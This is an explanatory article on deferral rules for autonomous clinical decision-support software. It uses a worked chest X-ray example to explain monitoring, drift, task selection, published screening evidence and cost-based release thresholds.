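# Deferral Rules for Automated Clinical Decision Support, Tied to Performance Monitoring

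## What a deferral rule is and how it is tied to monitoring

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a patient while they are making a decision about that patient's care. The standard example is the drug-interaction warning. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines and displays a message if two of them are dangerous together, but the patient receives nothing until the doctor signs. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by an emergency physician, gives this as the textbook case of software that assists a doctor.

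Some newer software goes further and drafts the order for a doctor to sign, or carries the order out. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* describes a Utah pilot in which a physician oversees the first 250 prescription renewals. After that, the software renews prescriptions from a list of 192 common drugs, and no human reviews the individual renewals. In radiology, an obvious candidate for this kind of automation is the normal chest X-ray. The software would read the film and issue a report of "normal" that no radiologist checks. *Releasing* a case means settling it on the software's output alone, without a clinician reviewing it.

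A *deferral rule* is a written rule for when software that can act alone must hand a decision to a clinician. Such software usually handles some cases itself and passes on the rest. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose an arrangement of this type, in which the algorithm acts alone on one subset of patients and supports clinicians on the others, according to defined criteria. When the rule is tied to monitoring, it also depends on the software's recent performance. The hospital keeps measuring performance after installation, and if it gets worse, the software is allowed to handle fewer kinds of case alone, or none.

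### Five levels of autonomy

The viewpoint article *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale for how much such software does by itself. The right-hand column below applies each level to an imaginary chest X-ray tool.

| Level | Name | What a chest X-ray tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the patient's earlier films beside the new one |
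| A1 | Advisory decision support | Marks a shadow on the lung and suggests a CT scan |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts a "normal" report, which goes out once a radiologist approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issues "normal" reports by itself, for adult outpatients only |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows a patient for months, orders repeat films and changes the schedule as results arrive |

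A level applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels at once. The X-ray tool could work at A3 for outpatients and at A1 in intensive care. The level depends on whether the software has authority to execute the action and whether a human authorizes the specific case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead in time the action reaches and whether the software's scope can adapt, but these do not determine the level.

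At A2, unlike A1, the software prepares actions that a computer could execute, and a person must give explicit, informed approval to each one. At A3, that approval is no longer required. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary, and release, as defined above, begins there.

The delegation boundary matters most for two reasons. First, a harmful error at A2 has to get past a clinician, whereas at A3 the software's error is enough. The clinician's check can still be weak. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order and placing one as different degrees of agency, but it also warns against human review that amounts to a nominal last step. Second, every approval or correction at A2 is also a measurement, since the hospital can count how often radiologists overrule the drafts. At A3 that count stops for the released cases, so the hospital can no longer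 see how the software performs where it acts alone. Monitoring has to replace the information that routine review used to supply.

Several other proposals also draw the line between advising and acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* identifies the move from advice to delegated execution as its critical transition. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarizes a draft Utah bill that separates "assistive" systems, which take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, from "directive" systems, which act before a provider has looked. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants the strictest regulation for systems that act directly on patient data.

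Agreeing on where the line falls does not settle what should happen beyond it. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* criticizes existing frameworks for not clearly specifying how human oversight should change as autonomy grows. Liu and Liu present their examples as illustrations of how to classify systems, not as evidence that delegated action is safe. They ask for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels, and they say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task.

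### The running example: 10,000 chest X-rays a month

A hypothetical hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 1,000 show a finding that needs action, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A tool gives each X-ray a score, its estimate of the probability that the X-ray shows such a finding. It releases 4,000 X-rays as normal, 10 of them wrongly. Clinicians read the other 6,000, including any that the tool *flags* (sends on as urgent).

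| | Finding | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the tool | 10 | 3,990 | 4,000 |
| Read by a clinician | 990 | 5,010 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Most of the subject's vocabulary can be defined from this table. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true findings that the tool picks up, which here means keeping the film for a clinician. The tool keeps 990 of 1,000, so its sensitivity is 99%. *Specificity* is the share of films without a finding that the tool treats as normal, here 3,990 of 9,000, or 44%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of films kept for clinicians that show a finding, here 990 of 6,000, or 16.5%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If only 2% of the hospital's films showed a finding, it would fall to about 3.5% with the same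 sensitivity and specificity.

A *threshold* is the score at which the tool changes how it handles a case. Suppose the hospital sets it at 1%, so the tool releases any film that scores below 1% and keeps the rest. A lower threshold would mean fewer missed findings but more reading, so the hospital has to weigh one against the other. *Calibration* is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. The 4,000 released films contain 10 findings, a rate of 0.25%, so if the tool is well calibrated, their scores average about 0.25%.

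Three more rates describe the deferral rule itself. In their definitions, an *event* is the condition or outcome that must not be missed, which in this hospital is a finding that needs action. The *event-release rate* is the share of all events that the tool releases without review, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The *released-group event rate* is the share of released cases that are events, here 10 of 4,000, or 0.25%. The *human-review rate* is the share of all cases that a clinician still has to review, here 60%.

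The event-release rate and the released-group event rate are calculated from the same ten mistakes, and it is easy to quote whichever looks better. If only 0.25% of a hospital's films showed a finding and a tool released 40% of the films at random, its released-group event rate would be 0.25%, the same as in the running example, but the tool would miss 40% of all findings.

The numbers in the example are invented but plausible. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review of published studies, found that software triaged an average of 42.3% of films autonomously. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, mostly because some studies drew on ordinary populations and others on patients likely to be ill. In one study of over half a million real-world cases, it was 54.8%. Average sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). The example's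 tool is more sensitive than average. At the average sensitivity, it would release 22 findings a month instead of 10.

In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 522 films of outpatients and general-practice patients at one English hospital trust. Two radiologists agreed that 458 were normal, which leaves 12% abnormal. That is close to the example's prevalence of 10%, although an abnormality does not always call for action.

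### A rule for each case and a rule for the system

A deferral rule tied to monitoring has two layers. The *case rule* determines whether a given film is safe to release. It usually takes the form that *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes, in which the model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and a human answers otherwise. That paper cites a 2017 demonstration on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which sending the cases the model was least confident about to a human raised accuracy on the rest. In the X-ray hospital, the case rule is the 1% threshold.

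The *system rule* determines whether the tool may release anything this month. This can't be judged from a single film, so the rule needs a *monitoring statistic*, a number that the hospital computes repeatedly after deployment to check whether the tool still performs as it did at approval. A simple system rule might allow releases only while the estimated event-release rate stays below 2%. If the estimate rises above that, the hospital can lower the threshold, stop using the tool for some group of patients, or order a *suspension*, which withdraws the tool's authority to release and sends every case to a clinician.

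Liu and Liu's controls have the same structure. The hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends an action when the conditions that supported it fail. The American Medical Association put the idea into a non-binding framework in October 2026. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance."

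A strict case rule is not enough on its own, because it depends on the score, and what a score means can change. *Drift* is a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters how well a model works. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray detectors. The new images have slightly different contrast, and some faint collapsed lungs that would have scored 5% now score 0.5%. The next month the tool again releases 4,000 films, but 40 of them show a finding. The event-release rate has risen from 1% to 4%, even though all 40 films complied with the case rule.

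Hardly anyone in the hospital would notice. Nobody reads the 4,000 released films, their number hasn't changed, and their average score may not have either. The clinicians who read the other 6,000 now see 960 findings a month instead of 990, but chance alone moves the monthly total by about 30 in either direction.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, study silent failures, which are wrong predictions with high confidence scores. They tested nine ways of computing confidence on skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans, and none reliably prevented silent failures. For chest X-rays, they progressively removed the least confident cases and averaged the error rate among those that remained. With the simplest confidence score, this average was 15.3% on familiar data and 23.1% on X-rays from a source excluded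 from the training data. They also point out that even a perfectly calibrated model can produce many silent failures.

More recently, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for chest X-rays. The researchers trained two standard image models on a Stanford collection and tested them on films from another hospital system. Accuracy, measured by AUC (the probability that a model scores a random film with the condition higher than a random film without it), was 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points lower on the new films. The models' average confidence on the films they got wrong was still between 0.70 and 0.83 out of 1. Adjusting the scores with data from the original hospital, a common remedy, raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease. The combination with the smallest average calibration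 error also had the most confident mistakes.

This compares two hospital systems, not two months in one hospital, and the accuracy at the original site is based on only 202 films. The average confidence of 0.83 is well below the 99% certainty required in the example, so a strict case rule would have held back many of these errors, though not necessarily all. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at films that showed a collapsed lung but scored 10% or less. For one of the models, the image regions behind the score were often at the edge of the picture, outside the lungs.

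Researchers disagree about whether a hospital could detect drift from the model's scores alone. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats changes in how machines acquire images as the most direct cause of silent failure, and proposes estimating accuracy from recalibrated confidence, without knowing the right answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that the model's own confidence could not reveal the problem under the shifts it simulated. Satellite images are very different from radiology images, but the same difficulty applies to both. Errors in the scores also affect any statistic computed from them, so such a statistic is a weak basis for a rule meant to catch bad scores.

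Other statistics, such as the recall rate, can work too. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe running Google's mammography software at two London screening services in 2023. They used *shadow mode*, recording the software's outputs without letting them affect care. The threshold had been set using 2016 data. After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it still ranked the mammograms well, but the threshold was wrong. The team adjusted the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

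Equipment may explain some drift of this kind. In the older images, Kelly and colleagues found a recall rate of 10.9% on a newer scanner model and 6.3% on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that using a separate threshold for each device cut the number of mammograms the software marked as suspicious by nearly a third.

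The London drift caused too many recalls, which is easier to spot than too few because a recall rate is available within days and can be calculated without knowing who has cancer. Such a rate would not have helped the X-ray hospital, where the tool released 4,000 films both before and after the new detectors arrived. To find the 40 missed findings, the hospital needs to know what the unread films show. The direct way to find out is to have a clinician check an *audit sample*, a random selection of released cases.

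## Which hospital tasks suit automation

A radiologist can check an audit sample of X-rays a week later because the images have not changed. Many hospital decisions cannot be rechecked this way. If software adjusts a patient's intravenous fluids overnight, nobody can later observe what a different dose would have done. A hospital therefore has to choose the task before it writes the deferral rule.

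Five properties of a task matter most: how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it, how much the decision depends on factors outside the data, how many cases there are, how soon the correct answer becomes known, and whether staff could resume the work themselves.

### The reasons for the criteria

A monitored rule reacts to errors that have already happened, so it suits tasks where the hospital can repair an error, or at least tolerate it, while evidence builds up. If the X-ray tool releases a film that shows pneumonia, the patient will often come back within days, still feverish, and a doctor will look again. Missing a collapsed lung may do much more harm, but there is still some chance to correct the error. A wrongly injected drug may leave no such chance. The direction of the error also matters, because keeping a normal film for a radiologist wastes a little reading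 time, while releasing an abnormal one delays treatment. Proposals for autonomous reporting therefore usually let the software act alone only on normal films.

Software can't take account of clinical context it doesn't receive. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray looks normal but who may still need a CT scan. A tool that reports this X-ray as normal has read the image correctly, but the patient could miss a scan they need. The tool's confidence score doesn't reflect that risk because it is based on the image alone.

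Clinicians notice the same gap in tools that work from patient records. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians who had used or tried such tools. The clinicians often complained that the software had no access to free-text notes, bedside observations or conversations with the patient. One intensive-care doctor expected to gain at the bedside "one or two pieces of reliable, better-quality data than the algorithm has available".

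High volume makes automation worthwhile. Chest X-rays account for about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to Nash and colleagues, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. High volume also makes changes in the error rate easier to detect. The tool in the running example wrongly releases ten findings a month, enough for a thorough auditor to compare one quarter with the next. At a clinic with 100 films a month, the same tool would wrongly release one finding every ten months. If its error rate quadrupled, the clinic would see one every two and a half months and could easily attribute the increase to chance.

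Finally, suspending the software is only a real option if staff can take the work back. In the running example, clinicians read 6,000 films a month and would have to read all 10,000 during a suspension, an increase of two-thirds. Their workload would rise by somewhat less than that, because the cases the software handles alone are likely to be the ones clinicians read fastest, as Jia and colleagues point out. But Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. Hospitals that automate because they are short of radiologists will find it hardest to manage without the software.

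### Why the speed of feedback matters most

A hospital can compensate for a task's weakness on most of these criteria. It can exclude patients whose history matters, pool its cases with those of other hospitals, or pay for spare radiologists. Slow feedback is harder to compensate for, because the hospital can't compute any statistic that measures harm directly until it has the true answers to some cases.

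In the example of the new X-ray detectors, the tool wrongly releases 30 extra findings every month while the hospital waits for answers. The damage before the first possible warning is therefore at least:

extra findings released = 30 per month × months until the true answer is known

This comes to about 7 findings if a radiologist rereads released films within a week, and 720 if the hospital has to wait two years for results. Both figures are minimums, because the first results are rarely conclusive. After two years, the manufacturer may well have changed the software too, so the hospital would be judging a version it no longer runs.

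For chest X-rays, the hospital can get a quick, though imperfect, reference answer at any time by paying a radiologist to reread the film. Screening mammograms are harder to check because the number of cancers counted depends on how long the hospital follows the women. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography software, includes studies that counted only the cancers found at screening. In those, between 0.64% and 0.71% of the mammograms came from women with cancer. In studies that also followed the women for 12 or 24 months, the range was 0.71% to 1.22%. Differences between populations may explain part of the gap, but follow-up also adds cancers that screening missed and cancers that developed afterwards.

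Rereading doesn't recover most of these. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's software on 115,973 older mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader had caught only 43.7% of the cancers known by the end of that period. If a hospital released mammograms and asked one radiologist to recheck a sample, the radiologist would probably overlook more than half of the cancers in it, and the released group would look much safer than it was.

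A hospital may never learn whether a treatment decision was right. When a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the hospital knows within days or weeks whether the patient survived, but not whether the same patient would have done better with less fluid. Comparing many patients could show whether less fluid is better on average, but doctors treat the sickest patients differently, so a simple comparison is misleading.

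Faster substitutes exist, such as the recall rate, which revealed the badly set threshold in London years before anyone could have counted the missed cancers. These substitutes show that the software has started to behave differently, but the hospital still needs true answers to learn whether patients are coming to harm. If it can't get those answers in time, it can't run a monitored deferral rule for that task.

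### Six factors and three pathways

Jia and colleagues offer a more detailed method for choosing tasks and cases. They use six factors to assign each case to one of three pathways. In "AI only", the software's prediction becomes the final decision. In "clinician only", the software makes no prediction and refers the case to a clinician. In "clinician and AI together", the clinician sees the prediction and makes the decision.

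| Factor | Question for developers and clinicians |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Does the task suit delegation, and exactly which data, outputs and patients does it involve? |
| Clinical context | What do clinicians know about the patient that the software cannot take in? |
| Criticality of the decision | How much does each possible output affect the patient's care? |
| AI confidence score | Do validation studies show that a high score means a reliable prediction? |
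| Failure modes of the AI | Which cases does the software often get wrong, even within its intended scope? |
| Failure modes of humans | Which cases do clinicians often get wrong, so that the software could help? |

The team considers the type of task first, because it can rule out delegation altogether. If the task can be delegated, the team specifies the permitted data, outputs and patients. It then considers the other five factors together and returns to them as the design develops.

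The criticality factor is their main addition to earlier schemes. They object that CoDoC, which relies on software when the software is confident and on humans otherwise, treats all decisions as equally serious. Under their approach, a finding of cancer goes to a clinician even when the software is confident.

Jia and colleagues prefer pathology and radiology to intensive care for automation because the work is mainly analysing images and laboratory results, which depends less on context. Intensive-care patients vary greatly, and their treatment must be adjusted in real time. The difference is one of degree, since Jia and colleagues insist that pathologists and radiologists also interpret what they see in light of the patient's history. But in radiology, a hospital can often write the relevant context into the deferral rule, for example by sending every film from a patient with unexplained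 weight loss to a radiologist. An intensive-care doctor notices too much at the bedside for anyone to list it all in a rule.

### The colon-biopsy tool

Jia and colleagues apply their criteria to COBIx, software that examines digital slides of colon and rectal biopsies. Such biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. Even a perfect tool could therefore release only 3% to 4% of a laboratory's samples.

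COBIx accepts slides from adults, stained with the two standard dyes. Some of these slides go straight to a pathologist because of what doctors know about the patient. Graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's tissues, is too rare for COBIx to have learned to detect it, so cases with a history of transplantation bypass the software. A case can also bypass the software if a doctor suspects a condition that it is known to detect poorly. The paper's hypothetical example is spirochetosis, a bacterial infection that barely alters the tissue.

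A quality check then removes slides that are folded or out of focus, contain too little colon tissue, or include tissue from the small bowel or anus, and these also go to a pathologist. COBIx classifies the remaining slides as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, depending on whether the abnormality is a tumour or precancerous growth and whether it is urgent. Even a small area of cancer makes the whole slide abnormal. Pathologists review high-confidence abnormal results with the prediction in view and can take the urgent ones first. For low-confidence results, the pathologist reads the slide and may ask for the prediction.

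For the remaining slides, which COBIx classifies as normal with high confidence, the rule also depends on what the doctor saw when inspecting the colon through a camera during the biopsy. If the colon looked normal, the software's report can go out without a pathologist's review. If anything looked abnormal, a pathologist reviews the slide regardless of the software's confidence.

The camera check is the most useful part of the design because it doesn't depend on the slide. A scanner fault or an unusual stain could mislead the software, but it can't change what the doctor saw. However, the check doesn't protect patients with microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic watery diarrhoea. Their colon usually looks normal through the camera and only the biopsy shows the disease, so their safety depends on the software alone.

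The COBIx rule does not use human failure modes. Jia and colleagues consider pathologists' errors too varied and poorly defined to use, and they suspect that the same cases are difficult for the software. Their article proposes the workflow but does not report a trial of it. Two of the authors co-founded and hold shares in Histofy, a digital pathology company, and a third occasionally works there.

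### Five tasks compared

The table applies the five criteria to five hospital tasks. The entries are judgements, and some would change from one hospital to another.

| Task | Cost of an error | Context outside the data | Volume | When the true answer is known | Taking the work back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest X-rays | Delayed treatment, often recoverable | Moderate: symptoms, smoking, earlier films | Very high | Within days, if a radiologist rereads the film | Possible while radiologists read the other films |
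| Screening mammograms | A cancer found months or years late | Low | High | One to three years | Hard once the second readers have gone |
| Clinical documentation | From trivial to a wrong drug in the record; correctable until someone acts on it | Moderate: gestures, examination, things left unsaid | Very high | Within minutes, if the clinician checks the note | Easy, but slower |
| Sepsis treatment | Organ damage or death within hours | High: bedside examination | Low | Outcome within weeks; the effect of another treatment, never | Easy if a doctor is already at the bedside |
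| Discharge from intensive care | Collapse on an ordinary ward | High: the patient's appearance, staffing on the ward | Low | Within days for patients who leave; never for those who stay | Easy |

Reading normal chest X-rays is the task best suited to automation. It requires some clinical context, but hospitals take many chest X-rays and can quickly find out whether a reading was correct. Mammograms are similarly numerous and require even less context, but it takes longer to learn whether a reading was correct, so it is hard to monitor software that releases results without a radiologist's review. A hospital can more easily justify using software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

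Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports time savings of 31% to 47% in pilots of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The drafts can contain factual errors, so clinicians now have to review and correct them. Their corrections also provide feedback on the software's performance. Right after the consultation, a clinician can tell that the patient never mentioned chest pain. A week later the memory has faded, and nobody can check the note unless the hospital kept a recording. Releasing notes without review would therefore remove the best check on their accuracy at the only time it is reliable.

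Sepsis treatment and discharge from intensive care are poorly suited to automation in terms of both context and feedback. In one study that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, 24 intensive-care clinicians tried a tool that recommended doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. One doctor dismissed a recommended dose as so small that it was "like sprinkling water on her". The patient's recovery or death would not have shown whether the doctor was right or the tool had found something that doctors overlook. For both tasks, software that only advises is the more defensible choice. Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians valued such advice during night shifts and with patients they didn't know.

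### Evidence from breast screening

Mammography has the largest field studies, but the software in them did not clear cases without a radiologist. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas, and a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

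*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of that interval, an 18% increase, is within the 20% the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

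Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the main result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI support against 93 without. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse than reading by two radiologists, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

The university also reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and had 44% less reading to do. A department that cut its staff in proportion would face 79% more reading if it withdrew the software. Outcome results in this field also take a long time. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026.

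*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger but non-randomized German study of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. All the women had double reading, so the software neither released cases nor reduced the number of readers. The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without).

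PRAIM's main weakness is that the radiologists chose whether to use the software. If they tended to switch it on for suspicious-looking mammograms, the AI group contained more cancers from the start. The published rates are also based on cancers that radiologists found, so they can't show how many the AI-supported readers missed.

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for software to replace. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a deployment at 109 sites in four states that therefore used software to add readings. A radiologist first read each mammogram with the software's help, so here too the software released no results on its own. If the software rated the mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast-imaging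 specialist also read it, which happened in 8.0% of 208,891 examinations.

Cancer detection rose from 4.59 per 1,000 in 370,692 earlier examinations at the same sites to 5.58 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. About six more women were recalled for each additional cancer detected. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes between 2021 and 2022 may have contributed, although the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for age, race, breast density and the individual radiologist. They had too little follow-up to count missed cancers, and they couldn't separate the effect of the software's markings from that of the extra readings. All nine authors work for, own shares in or advise DeepHealth, which makes the software.

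Two other studies tested bigger roles for AI, but only on old mammograms. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software, which cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. A human would still have read every mammogram. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 simulation that removed the human reader for some women. Swedish researchers used mammograms from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without, and assigned those with the lowest scores to a "no radiologist" stream. They concluded that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. This standard does not count the cancers that radiologists miss, and a human reader would not find those in an audit either.

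### Evidence from chest X-rays

Chest X-ray studies come closer to release, because researchers designed many of them around software that reports normal films on its own. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the rapid review that supports the plausibility of the running example, covers 11 of these studies. The table below uses the review's counts for six of them. It treats every film classed as abnormal in a study as an event, although many abnormalities need no action.

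| Study population | Films | Share released | Event-release rate | Released-group event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive check-ups, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% (doubtful) | 0.09% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.10% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
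| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |

The first three rows have almost the same released-group event rate, about one film in a thousand. Yet the software in the Indian study would have released a third of all abnormal films, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the Emirates. The Indian event rate was still low because few films in the sample were abnormal, as in the earlier example of random release. The pattern is the opposite in Denmark. The software released fewer than 1% of the abnormal films, but 72% of the patients had one, so the few films it released still included ten abnormal ones.

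The Moscow event-release rate is hard to believe. The review's counts contain no false alarms among 575,549 films, which would mean that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had abnormal chests, while the same review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The reviewers seem to have counted every film that the software kept as truly abnormal. At a prevalence of 1% to 20%, the 290 missed findings would be between 5% and 0.25% of all abnormal films. Vasilev, who led the Moscow study and is the review's first author, gives the rate of clinically significant discrepancies as 0.05%, which matches 290 divided by all the films, including those that the software did not release.

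The review says the Danish software automated 28.0% of all films, but that is its share of *normal* films. The review's own counts give 8.5% for all films, as shown in the table. The average share of 42.3%, quoted earlier, is an unweighted mean, so a collection of 810 films counts as much towards it as one of 1.3 million.

Nash and colleagues note that "normal" has no agreed definition, which accounts for some of the variation. The Danish researchers counted chronic changes and anatomical variants as abnormal, so some of their ten missed films may have been harmless. Patient selection matters too. The Dutch films in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) came from two hospitals over two weeks in 2016. The researchers left out children, follow-up films and films taken at the bedside, so a hospital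 that used the same software on bedside films would have no evidence to support doing so.

Nine of the 11 studies used films that hospitals had already collected. The Moscow and Singapore studies ran on films as they arrived, but Vasilev concludes that the law must change before autonomous use begins. All 11 studies measured missed findings by comparison with human readings. They test what release would have done, but none shows what happens to patients when nobody reads the films.

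Europe allows one product, the ChestLink software used in the Danish study, to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It received the European safety mark in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Its developer, Oxipit, says it may automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily chest X-ray reporting. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports by clinicians. If the clinician and the software had both missed the same nodule, the comparison would have counted it as agreement.

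The vendor Oxipit and Leiden University Medical Centre first tried to generate complete chest X-ray reports. Oxipit writes that full automation "proved premature" because the algorithm couldn't take in the relevant clinical context. They switched to sorting films into normal and abnormal, and put the results into the radiologists' worklist.

### Whether anyone can know that a case is low-risk

One could object that nobody knows which cases are low-risk until afterwards. In the running example, all 4,000 released films looked safe when the tool scored them, but ten of the patients had a finding that needed action. If any information available at the time had distinguished those ten, a better rule would have held back their films. On this view, "low-risk" only describes how the cases turned out.

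The hospital sets the criteria before the case arrives. In the colon-biopsy rule, a pathologist can skip a slide only if the patient is an adult with no history of transplantation, the slide is in focus, the software's confidence is high and the camera showed nothing abnormal. Staff can check all of this without knowing the diagnosis. They can also apply the criteria to last year's already diagnosed biopsies and count the errors. This lets them predict, for the group as a whole, that about ten of every 4,000 cases that meet the criteria will turn out badly. The hospital can test that prediction before it puts the rule into use, and compare the rate with that among patients whom clinicians send home. Oxipit similarly starts its installations by analyzing a couple of years of the hospital's own X-rays and reports.

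This reply doesn't make any individual patient safe, and it depends on how the hospital chooses its criteria. If staff try 20 thresholds on last year's cases and keep the one that missed the fewest, part of its apparent safety is luck. To find out how much, they need to test that threshold on cases they didn't use to choose it.

The reply also depends on past cases with known answers, which intensive care doesn't have. Records show what happened to the patients whom doctors discharged, but not how the patients who stayed would have fared on an ordinary ward. Those are the cases in which a discharge tool would depart from current practice. The hospital could find out how they would have fared only by discharging patients whom its doctors wanted to keep.

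## How a single case is kept or handed to a clinician

In the running example, the hospital simply picked a threshold of 1%. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed finding causes, how much a clinician's time costs, and how often clinicians miss findings themselves.

### A threshold based on costs

In 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can withhold an answer, and how much accuracy they gain by withholding more often. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the framework that followed. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld answer a fixed penalty of c, so the classifier should answer only if its estimated probability of being correct is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.01, that threshold is 99%.

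A hospital has to change this in two ways. A missed finding and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, and the clinician who takes over can also be wrong. Let p be the probability that a film shows a finding, M the cost of missing one, R the cost of a human reading, and m the share of findings that clinicians miss. Then:

cost of releasing the film = p × M

cost of having a clinician read it = R + p × m × M

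Releasing is cheaper when p × M is less than R + p × m × M, which rearranges to:

release only if p < R / (M × (1 − m))

If a missed finding is as bad as 200 readings and clinicians miss 10% of findings, the limit is 1 / (200 × 0.9), or about 0.56%. For a film that scores 0.3%, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.6 readings if the tool releases it and 1.06 if a clinician reads it, so the tool should release it. At 0.8%, the expected loss is 1.6 readings for release and 1.16 for reading, so a clinician should see the film.

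The hospital can also work backwards from a threshold to the tradeoff it implies. With the same miss rate, a threshold of 1% is correct only if avoiding one missed finding is worth about 111 readings. If the doctors who chose 1% think it is worth more than that, they should lower the threshold.

The hospital can use the same weighting, in which one missed finding counts as 200 readings, to judge whether the tool helps overall. Releasing 4,000 films saves clinicians 4,000 readings. The tool misses ten findings, of which clinicians would have missed one, so the extra harm is nine findings, or 1,800 readings, and the hospital is better off with the tool. After the change of X-ray detectors, the tool misses 40 findings, 36 more than clinicians would have missed. The extra harm is then equivalent to 7,200 readings, and the hospital is worse off than it would be without the tool.

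The formula leaves out false alarms by clinicians. If they order an unnecessary CT scan for 5% of normal films, and each scan costs as much as ten readings, human review becomes more expensive and the limit rises to about 0.83%.

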